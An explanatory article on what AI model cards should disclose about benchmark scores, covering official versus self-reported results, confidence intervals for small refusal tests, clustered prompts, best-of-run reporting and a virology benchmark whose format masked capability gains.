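# What a safety-relevant model card should disclose about small-sample, non-official and self-reported benchmark results

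## What is a benchmark claim in a model card?

A model card is a public document in which an AI developer describes a model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. Some developers call it a system card or a model report. Much of the evidence in a card consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks (its items) and a method for scoring the answers. A benchmark claim is a statement that a particular model got a particular score on a benchmark. Readers can't tell from the score alone what the developer measured, how, or on how much evidence, and if they guess, they may think the model is safer than it is.

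### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one-to-two-page record to accompany each released model. The proposal responded to concern that models fail more often for some groups than for others. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, made more errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after companies had deployed the systems. The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

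Mitchell and colleagues already wanted developers to report confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved a score, and to explain how they calculated them. Their sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives 95% intervals. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They thought it unlikely that cards would soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not, and recommended third-party audits to complement the cards.

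The model card format spread. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) presented a Google toolkit with a standard template, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards. Cards have since developed in two very different directions.

Developers of the most capable models write book-length documents. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas, including cyberattack, alignment and the model's welfare, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The June card for the preceding model, Claude Fable 5, was 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

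Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often come with very little documentation. Many are hosted on Hugging Face, where a developer can record a score in a small structured file. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the file must include the dataset, the task and the value, while the dataset revision, the date, the source and any notes on the set-up are optional. The documentation's minimal example reports a score of 0.412 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with none of the optional details.

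In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a one-page summary for existing models from what was on record. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, they marked the metric as not available for six of eleven capability benchmarks and had no safety test to enter. For a model in the OLMo-2 series, they entered one safety score, 80.6, also without a metric. They attribute part of the problem to the original model card template, which predates general-purpose models. It has no instruction to tie each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompting method and a metric, and no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

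### The parts of a score

A benchmark claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" gives only a model, a benchmark and a number. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) use this example to show how much such a claim leaves out. They place every score on a path through five levels.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | The MATH family |
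| Composite | A package that presents several benchmarks together | The collection run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models |
| Benchmark | One dataset with one scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A subdivision of the dataset | Advanced math |
| Metric | The rule that turns answers into a score | Accuracy |

A reader who knows the path can see that "MATH" meant one portion of one member of a family, and that 0.994 is a share of correct answers. The path specifies the items and the metric. The number also depends on the model, the harness, the run and the reporter, so a reader needs to know those too.

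The model name in a benchmark claim may not make clear what was tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, but a score for one may not hold for the other. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes answered instead. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted those substitute answers, so its results reflected a blend of two models. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Developers can also name the wrong model. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

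The harness is the software that prompts the model, collects its answers and scores them. A run is one pass over the items under fixed settings, such as how random the model's replies are and how long they may be. The reporter is whoever publishes the result, which in a model card is usually the developer. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* notes that scores in model cards, unlike those on leaderboards, often come from the model's author.

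Changing these parts can change a score substantially even when the benchmark's name stays the same. Reuel and colleagues found three organisations reporting scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and they think differences in set-up are probably the cause. The highest score came from Artificial Analysis, which is also the source named in the path for the 0.994 score. A different split or reasoning setting could explain the half-point difference between those two scores, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

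### Official is not the same as independent

A score is official if the benchmark's maintainers produced it, or accepted it, under their published rules. Any run outside that procedure is a local run, whoever makes it. A score is self-reported, or first-party, if the model's developer publishes it, and independent, or third-party, if someone else produced it. All four combinations occur, although people often confuse whether a score followed the official procedure with who has a stake in it.

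Anthropic's September card includes both official, independent results and local, self-reported ones. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and keeps a semi-private set of items. It reported verified scores for Claude Fable 5.1 of 97.5% on the first version and 90% on the second, so these scores are official and independent. For GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reading professional documents, Anthropic used an internal harness. It shortened oversized files that Surge would have dropped, replaced Surge's choice of AI judge with one of its own models, and reported the average share of marking criteria met rather than the share of tasks with every criterion met. The resulting score of 85.4% is local and self-reported. To Anthropic's credit, the card mentions all three changes.

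METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in training a small language model quickly. The result is independent of the model's developer, but it is local because it comes from METR's version rather than the competition itself.

People tend to overlook that a benchmark result can be both official and self-reported. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched a feature, described in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), that lets a benchmark's dataset page host a leaderboard and collect scores automatically from model pages. A developer can submit its own score and have it appear on the benchmark's leaderboard. Such a score is official only in a weak sense, because the maintainers accept it without running anything themselves. Other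 people can add scores too, although EvalEval, the coalition behind *Evaluation Cards*, points out that a model's author can hide results on the model's own page.

Both distinctions have borderline cases. Artificial Analysis takes 220 tasks from OpenAI's benchmark GDPval and ranks models on them by its own method, under the name GDPval-AA. Its results are official for GDPval-AA and local for GDPval, so anyone who calls a result "official" needs to name the benchmark. Independence comes in degrees. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it for the card. The assessment drew primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) describes the same terms for its review of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Readers should treat such a review as an outside judgement based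 largely on the developer's own information. Reuel and colleagues' source data has a third label, "collaborative", for cases that fit neither category.

The word "verified" is also confusing because its meaning depends on the site. On Hugging Face, a "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on the platform's own computing service with a standard tool. On the Evaluation Cards site, it means that an organisation submitted the data through its own account, according to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*. If that organisation developed the model, the checkmark means that the score is self-reported, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers would assume.

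### Two kinds of safety claim

Most scores in a model card have little to do with safety. A score is safety-relevant when it supports the conclusion either that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that a safeguard or good behaviour is present.

Anthropic's September card contains both. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of its CB-2 threshold, the point at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. On behaviour, it reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model's reply did not facilitate the harm. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, contains the same pair of claims.

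An error can make a model look safer than it is by lowering its score on a capability test or raising its score on a test of behaviour, such as refusal. A capability score can be too low because of weak elicitation, meaning that the prompting, tools and tuning did not bring out all that the model can do. A refusal score can be too high because, for example, the prompts were easy to recognise as harmful or the marking was lenient.

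Refusals can lower a model's benchmark score without reducing its underlying capability. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, but refuses half of all questions at random. It will score about 30. If the developer treats any score under 40 as a sign that the capability is absent, the model passes, but anyone who finds a way around the refusals has a model that scores 60. Vals AI saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a low score there would have reflected its safeguards and revealed almost nothing about its knowledge. Anthropic deals with this by testing the Mythos 5.1 configuration when it wants to measure underlying capability and the Fable 5.1 configuration when it wants to measure what ordinary users experience.

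A fault in the test harness can make a model look safer on tests of both dangerous capability and refusal. If the software loses a reply and records a blank, the blank counts as a failure on the capability test and may count as a harmless response on the refusal test.

A reader therefore needs to know how hard the developer tried to raise a capability score or lower a refusal score. A capability claim also needs a stated threshold between safe and unsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that the card left unclear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

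### "Refuses 98% of harmful requests"

Consider an invented card whose entire entry on misuse is "refuses 98% of harmful requests". The figure is realistic. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%, with a margin of 0.29 points and a note that the tests were in English only. The invented card has no margin and no note. From its one line a reader cannot tell:

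- Which version of the model the developer tested, and what surrounded it. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of prompts when testers reached it directly, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site, where standing instructions include safety guidance. The rate of failure differs by a factor of eleven.
- How many prompts there were, where they came from, and which harms and languages they covered. Anthropic's test spans 16 policy areas and seven languages.
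- What counted as a refusal. In one of Anthropic's scenarios the model declined to name an injection dose and then went into detail on how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict marking flagged many replies of this kind, and a looser rule could have passed them.
- How many runs the developer made, under which settings, and whether 98% is the average or the best of them.
- Whether the prompts belong to a published benchmark, and if so in which revision and with what involvement from its maintainers.
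- Who ran the test, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it.
- How often the model turns down harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100%.

The invented figure comes from a single local run, in which the developer gave the model 50 prompts through its own harness and the model refused 49. The line is accurate for that run, but its wording covers harmful requests in general. The same wording would also fit 4,900 refusals out of 5,000, which would be far stronger evidence. With only 50 prompts, each reply changes the result by two percentage points, so one different reply would have changed the figure on the card to 96% or 100%.

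## How much can a score from a small sample show?

The invented card's 98% came from 49 refusals in 50 prompts. With 50 other prompts of the same kind, the same model might have refused 47 times, or all 50. A confidence interval is a range that accounts for this chance variation. If the test were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, is meant to contain the model's true refusal rate. There are several ways to calculate the range, and the most common one is very inaccurate when the test is small and the score is close to 100%.

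### Four intervals for 49 out of 50

Write $n$ for the number of prompts, $x$ for the number of refusals and $\hat{p} = x/n$ for the score. If the prompts are independent of one another, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

A model that refuses 49 of 50 requests scores 98%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The normal-approximation interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this interval for language-model benchmarks. For 49 of 50, it runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, although no model can refuse more than 100% of requests. The result is worse for 50 refusals out of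 50, because the standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 50 prompts leave no uncertainty about the refusal rate.

The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the observed score. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates it at each candidate for the true rate instead, and keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. Solving for the two end points gives

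$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For a score of 49 out of 50 (98%), the range is 89.5% to 99.6%. It extends much further below the score than above it, and it can't go above 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end $\theta_L$ is the true rate at which 49 or more refusals would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end $\theta_U$ is the rate at which 49 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

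$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\theta_L^k(1-\theta_L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\theta_U^k(1-\theta_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

With a perfect score, the upper end is 100%. This method guarantees that the interval will contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests (its coverage), but the intervals tend to be wider than they need to be as a result.

The fourth method, which is Bayesian, starts by treating every refusal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Updating on the results yields a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + x$ and $1 + n - x$, and the middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals the same way.

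| Method | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Coverage with 50 prompts if the true rate is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 94.1% to 101.9% | 100% to 100% | 64% |
| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92.9% to 100% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 89.4% to 99.95% | 92.9% to 100% | 98% |
| Beta posterior | 89.6% to 99.5% | 93.0% to 99.95% | 92% |

The 64% arises because a model with a true refusal rate of 98% will refuse all 50 requests in 36% of tests ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). In each of those tests, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern across many sample sizes and true rates. The normal interval's coverage is consistently below 95%, and is lowest with few items and high scores. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage in the paper is 89%,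 with 11 items and a true rate of 95%.

The choice among the other three methods matters little for the invented card. By any of them, "refuses 98% of harmful requests" is consistent with a failure rate of half a percent or less, and also with one of more than 10%. Somebody deciding whether to deploy the model would probably treat those two cases very differently.

### What a perfect score rules out

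A perfect refusal score still needs an interval, because a model with a real weakness can refuse every prompt in a small sample. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the chance of a perfect score on $n$ prompts is $\theta^n$. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests will refuse 50 out of 50 prompts about 60% of the time.

For 50 out of 50, setting $\theta^{50} = 0.025$ in the same expression gives an exact interval with a lower end of 92.9%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. A perfect score on a smaller test is compatible with a higher failure rate. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when chatbots step in to protect a user, ran 30 trials for each combination of model and setting. It reports Wilson intervals because so many of the rates were at or near 0% or 100%. Even 30 out of 30 has a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%.

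How many failure-free prompts would it take to show that the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence? The test has to be long enough that a model failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of a clean sheet:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 prompts and no failures. This is a one-sided bound, which suits a claim that a rate is below some ceiling. A two-sided interval, which puts only 2.5% on each side, would need 368 prompts. The same one-sided calculation gives 59 prompts for a ceiling of 5% and 2,995 for a ceiling of 0.1%. After $n$ prompts with no failures, the 95% ceiling is about $3/n$. With one failure, the developer needs 473 prompts to keep the ceiling below 1%.

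The invented card's 50 prompts were too few to support a claim that strong, however the model responded. A developer can do this calculation before running the test, and a reader can do it afterwards if the card gives the number of prompts.

### The dispute over the normal approximation

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should stop using intervals based on the central limit theorem when they have fewer than a few hundred data points. They tested interval methods on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0% and 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

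At 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Coverage falls quickly on smaller tests, to roughly 77% at ten items and 50% at three by an exact calculation for the same set-up, mainly because all-pass and all-fail results become common and produce intervals of zero width. Bootstrap intervals, which repeatedly resample the observed results to estimate how much the average varies, also fell well short of their stated level. If a model refuses all 50 requests, every resample also contains 50 refusals, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated level at every sample size.

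The failures also occur with real data. Bowyer and colleagues found that some confidence intervals based on the normal approximation had zero width or extended beyond the possible range of scores on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

Their set-up favours the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method starts from. They reran the simulations with other distributions, including ones in which models tend to do very well or very badly. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, though this problem faded fairly quickly with more data. Their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal intervals. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is less harmful than one that is too narrow.

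Arawjo's later paper, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), supports most of their advice. It compared a larger set of methods on tests of 15 to 100 items, using both simulated data and random subsets of real benchmark results. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score, and warns more strongly against most bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

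Bowyer and colleagues criticize Miller's methods, but they disagree with Miller less than their paper suggests. Miller writes about benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, and suggests that new ones should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of items. For example, for 4,900 refusals out of 5,000, the normal and Wilson intervals are both 97.6% to 98.4%. Miller also points out that most published scores had no error bars, and proposes printing the number of questions and the standard error beside each score.

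For safety scores, the normal approximation works only when the test is likely to contain enough failures, and a large number of items doesn't guarantee that. If a model fails on one request in a thousand, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of recording no failures, in which case the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Safety results often lie at one end of the scale, so a card should use the Wilson or exact interval whenever failures are few, even on a large test.

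### When prompts resemble one another

All four intervals assume that items are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. A reading test may include ten questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may include the same question in several languages. A model that misreads the passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so ten related questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

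Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds to the usual variance a term for how far results within a group move together. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on item $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ for the average score,

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

The extra term is close to zero if results within groups are unrelated, but if they always agree, each group counts as one observation. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was only 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test, but 1.9 times on MGSM, which has the same arithmetic problems in many languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, another reading test. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, a threefold increase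 means that the DROP questions gave about the same precision as a ninth as many independent ones.

Safety test sets are prone to the same problem, because developers often create several prompts by rewording one scenario. Suppose the 50 prompts on the invented card were ten scenarios, each worded five ways, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for equal groups, the variance of the score would be $1 + (5-1) \times 0.5 = 3$ times as large as with 50 independent prompts, so the test would be about as precise as one with 17 independent prompts.

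Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction is not enough on small tests. In their simulations of clustered benchmarks, the clustered normal intervals covered the true rate too rarely, as did the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore the grouping. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group reached the stated coverage at all sizes. Miller identified a real problem, but the correction needs many groups to work. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, built HiBayES for such cases, a framework whose models allow for nested groups and evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A developer who would rather not fit such a model can at least report the number of scenarios as well as the number of prompts.

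### Is 49 out of 50 better than 45 out of 50?

Model cards often compare a new model with the previous one. Suppose the previous model refused 45 of 50 prompts and the new one refused 49 of the same 50. The rise from 90% to 98% looks like clear progress, since failures fell from five to one.

Because both models faced the same prompts, the right test uses only the prompts on which they differ. Prompts that both refused, or that both failed to refuse, don't help show which model is better. If the new model's one failure is also among the old model's five, the models differ on four prompts, and the new model did better on all four. If the models were equally safe, each of those prompts would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a four-to-zero split in either direction would be $2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$. If instead the new model failed on a prompt that the old one refused,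 they differ on six prompts, and the new model did better on five. For equally safe models, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.22.

Neither figure is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. This procedure is the exact form of McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends a slightly less strict version, the mid-p test, which gives 0.06 and 0.125 for the two cases, so neither difference is significant under that version either. To reach significance under the exact test, the new model would have to do better on at least six prompts and worse on none.

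A non-significant result doesn't show that the models are equally safe either. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian paired method for estimating the difference between them. Arawjo found that an older and much faster formula, by Bonett and Price, does better in the worst cases. If the two models had no failures in common, that formula gives a range from about 3 points worse to 18 points better, so the test was too small to show which model is safer.

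Readers can run the paired test only if the developer publishes results for each prompt, or at least the number of prompts on which the models differed. With only the two totals, they must treat the samples as unrelated, which usually wastes information. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question-by-question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. The models tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing removes much of the noise without requiring more prompts.

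A developer can also work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. Miller gives the formula

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two models' long-run scores varies from question to question. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, and $K$ is the number of answers per question. For the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first bracket is $1.96 + 0.84$. Miller's example uses a difference of three points and no variation between answers, which gives about 969 questions. But the example mistakenly uses an $\omega^2$ of 1/9. The variances and correlation that Miller assumes give 1/12, which lowers the result to about 727. Many safety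 tests have far fewer questions than either number, so small differences between models on those tests deserve little weight.

### Why more runs do not replace more prompts

A developer can get more data from 50 prompts by running them again, because a language model's output is usually partly random and may differ between runs. If the developer ran the 50 prompts 100 times and the model always complied with the same one and refused the other 49, the total would be 4,900 refusals out of 5,000. This is much weaker evidence than the same count from 5,000 different prompts, because the developer has still seen the model handle only 50 kinds of request.

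How useful the repetition is depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

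Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different intervals. In the example with 100 runs, the model's benchmark accuracy is 98% with hardly any uncertainty, because it behaved the same way every time. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about ten points, because another 50 prompts might have contained none of the requests it mishandles, or several. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also says that the ordinary standard error, calculated across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

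Readers of a safety claim nearly always want generalized accuracy, because users will send prompts other than the 50 tested. But the interval only covers requests like the ones tested, as if the prompts had been drawn at random from a larger pool, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. If the developer's staff wrote the prompts in an afternoon, no formula can extend the result to the requests a determined attacker would think of.

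Miller's analysis shows how much repetition can achieve. The variance of a score has one part that comes from which questions are on the test and another that comes from randomness in the answers. With $K$ answers per question, only the second part shrinks:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where, in this formula, $x$ is the model's long-run average on a question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its answers to question $i$. In Miller's example the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from impossible to certain. Going from one answer to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to six cuts it by five ninths. Even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds. On those assumptions, an infinite number of runs on 50 prompts is worth the same as a single run on 150.

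Real data can be less favourable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, running each of twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The ordinary standard error for 31.4% of 500 tasks is 2.1 points. Averaging over unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 1.8, because most of the uncertainty about how this agent would do on other tasks comes from the choice of tasks.

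*Not the Same Protector* uses a single scenario for all its trials, 30 per cell, and explicitly warns that its intervals therefore do not support conclusions about how the models behave in other scenarios.

Repeated runs can show whether a model fails on the same items each time, which extra prompts can't. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails unpredictably. Their accuracy may be identical, but a developer can fix or block the first agent's failures much more easily. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of one model on a coding benchmark gave overall scores with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

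A single run can't separate the two sources of variation, but it can still support a valid interval for generalized accuracy, because the spread of results across prompts reflects both. The calculation leaves out some uncertainty, however many prompts or runs there are. For example, if an AI judge marks the replies, a different judge might favour a different model, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding items does not reduce that part of the error.

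### What happens when a developer reports the best run

Run-to-run variation also lets a developer choose which score to report. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, each agent's highest and lowest scores across ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. One agent averaged 23.9%, but a developer could have reported a run at 21.4% or one at 26.4%.

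Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Rounding differences in the hardware and the way servers batch requests still led to different words, and early differences had large effects. In one pair of runs, the model's first 93 tokens (word fragments) were identical. It then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code more broadly in the other. In the first run it put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it succeeded.

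Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can change what the test measures. For example, a model might refuse each of 50 harmful prompts nine times out of ten at its normal temperature. If its most likely reply to every prompt is a refusal, it could score 100% at temperature zero, even though users at the normal temperature would get a harmful answer to one in ten of these requests.

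If a developer makes five runs and reports only the highest score, that score lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true average, assuming run scores follow a bell curve. That is a fair assumption for these agents, since 11 of the 12 groups of runs passed a standard check for it. Picking the best of five runs adds about 1.7 points at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, and about 2.1 points at the largest, 1.8. The best of ten runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true average. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim improvements of only two or three points. They calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement at the median level of noise takes nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

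Scores from small tests vary more by chance, so reporting only the best of several runs inflates the result more. If a model has a 96% chance of refusing each of 50 prompts, one run has a 40% chance of scoring 98% or higher, but the best of five runs has a 92% chance. The best of five averages 98.8%, which implies a failure rate of 1.2% instead of the true 4%. An interval calculated from the best run would not reveal this, because the formulas apply only when nobody chose the run for its result.

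Two models can also look equally good when only the best run of each is reported. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, models from the Opus and Qwen families had the same top score of 0.80, but Qwen's other runs did not reproduce it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. A developer may do this without thinking of it as cheating, for example by rerunning a test after a disappointing score, blaming the first result on a glitch and keeping the second.

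On a test of dangerous capability, reporting only the lowest-scoring run would be misleading. The simplest protection is to report the average over all runs, the number of runs, and how much their scores varied. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is a separate metric, which is legitimate if the card names it.

### The facts that a reader needs

The calculations above all depend on a few facts that a model card can state in one line. The card should give the number of items tested, preferably with the number of successes, because a reader can work out any of the four intervals from "49 of 50". If the items come in groups, the card should also give the number of groups.

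The card should also give the number of items in the full test and explain how the developer chose any subset. Fifty prompts drawn at random from 500 are a fair sample of the 500, but the first 50 in the file may all concern one kind of harm, and the 50 that ran without technical errors may be the shortest or easiest. An interval accounts only for chance variation in a random draw, so it can't correct for a selection that wasn't random. If the developer tested the full set, the card should say so, because otherwise a reader can't rule out a subset.

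The model card should also state how many runs the developer made and whether the score is their average, the only result or a selected one. If the developer ran each prompt several times, it should average the results for each prompt before calculating a confidence interval across prompts. Treating 100 answers to each of 50 prompts as 5,000 independent results would make the interval about ten times too narrow if the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time.

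Finally, an interval needs a label with its type and level. For example, Anthropic gave a margin of 0.29 points for Claude Opus 4.1's harmless response rate of 98.76%. A reader who saw such a margin without a label couldn't tell whether it was half the width of a 95% interval, which would fit a test of about 5,600 independent prompts, or one standard error, which would fit about 1,460. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, most error bars on AI benchmarks have no clear label. One of its examples is an Anthropic chart whose note attributes the error bars to "bootstrap sampling within problems" but gives neither their type nor a confidence level. Taken literally, sampling within problems keeps the set of problems fixed, so the bars would reflect only variation between runs and would apply to benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.

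If the invented card's developer had drawn the prompts at random from a set of 400, the entry could read: "Refused 49 of 50 prompts drawn at random from a set of 400 (98%; 95% Wilson interval 89.5% to 99.6%); one run."

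## Which metric and scoring method produced the score?

The rewritten entry for the invented card gives the sample, the interval and the number of runs, but not what counted as a refusal. Readers can rarely tell that kind of detail from a benchmark's name, because testers can present the same items in different formats and score the replies by different rules. In 2025, one such choice hid an improvement in a dangerous capability.

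### How an easier format hid progress in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers how to fix laboratory experiments with viruses. This takes practical knowledge that someone trying to make a biological weapon might lack. In the system card for its model o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 scored 59% on 350 of SecureBio's questions in a single-answer multiple-choice format, the same score as the older model o1.

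*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this with the designers' own results. SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model must identify all the correct options. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out. But readers of the card could not have known that a harder version would show a difference between the two models.

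A model gets a single-answer question right if it ranks the correct option above the others. To get a multiple-response question right, it has to correctly accept or reject every option. Suppose o1 and o3 both rank the true explanation of a failed experiment first, but o1 would also accept a plausible false one that o3 rejects. Both get the single-answer question right, even though o3 gives better laboratory advice. Random guesses also succeed less often in the multiple-response format. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time if one option is correct, and about 3% of the time if any combination could be correct.

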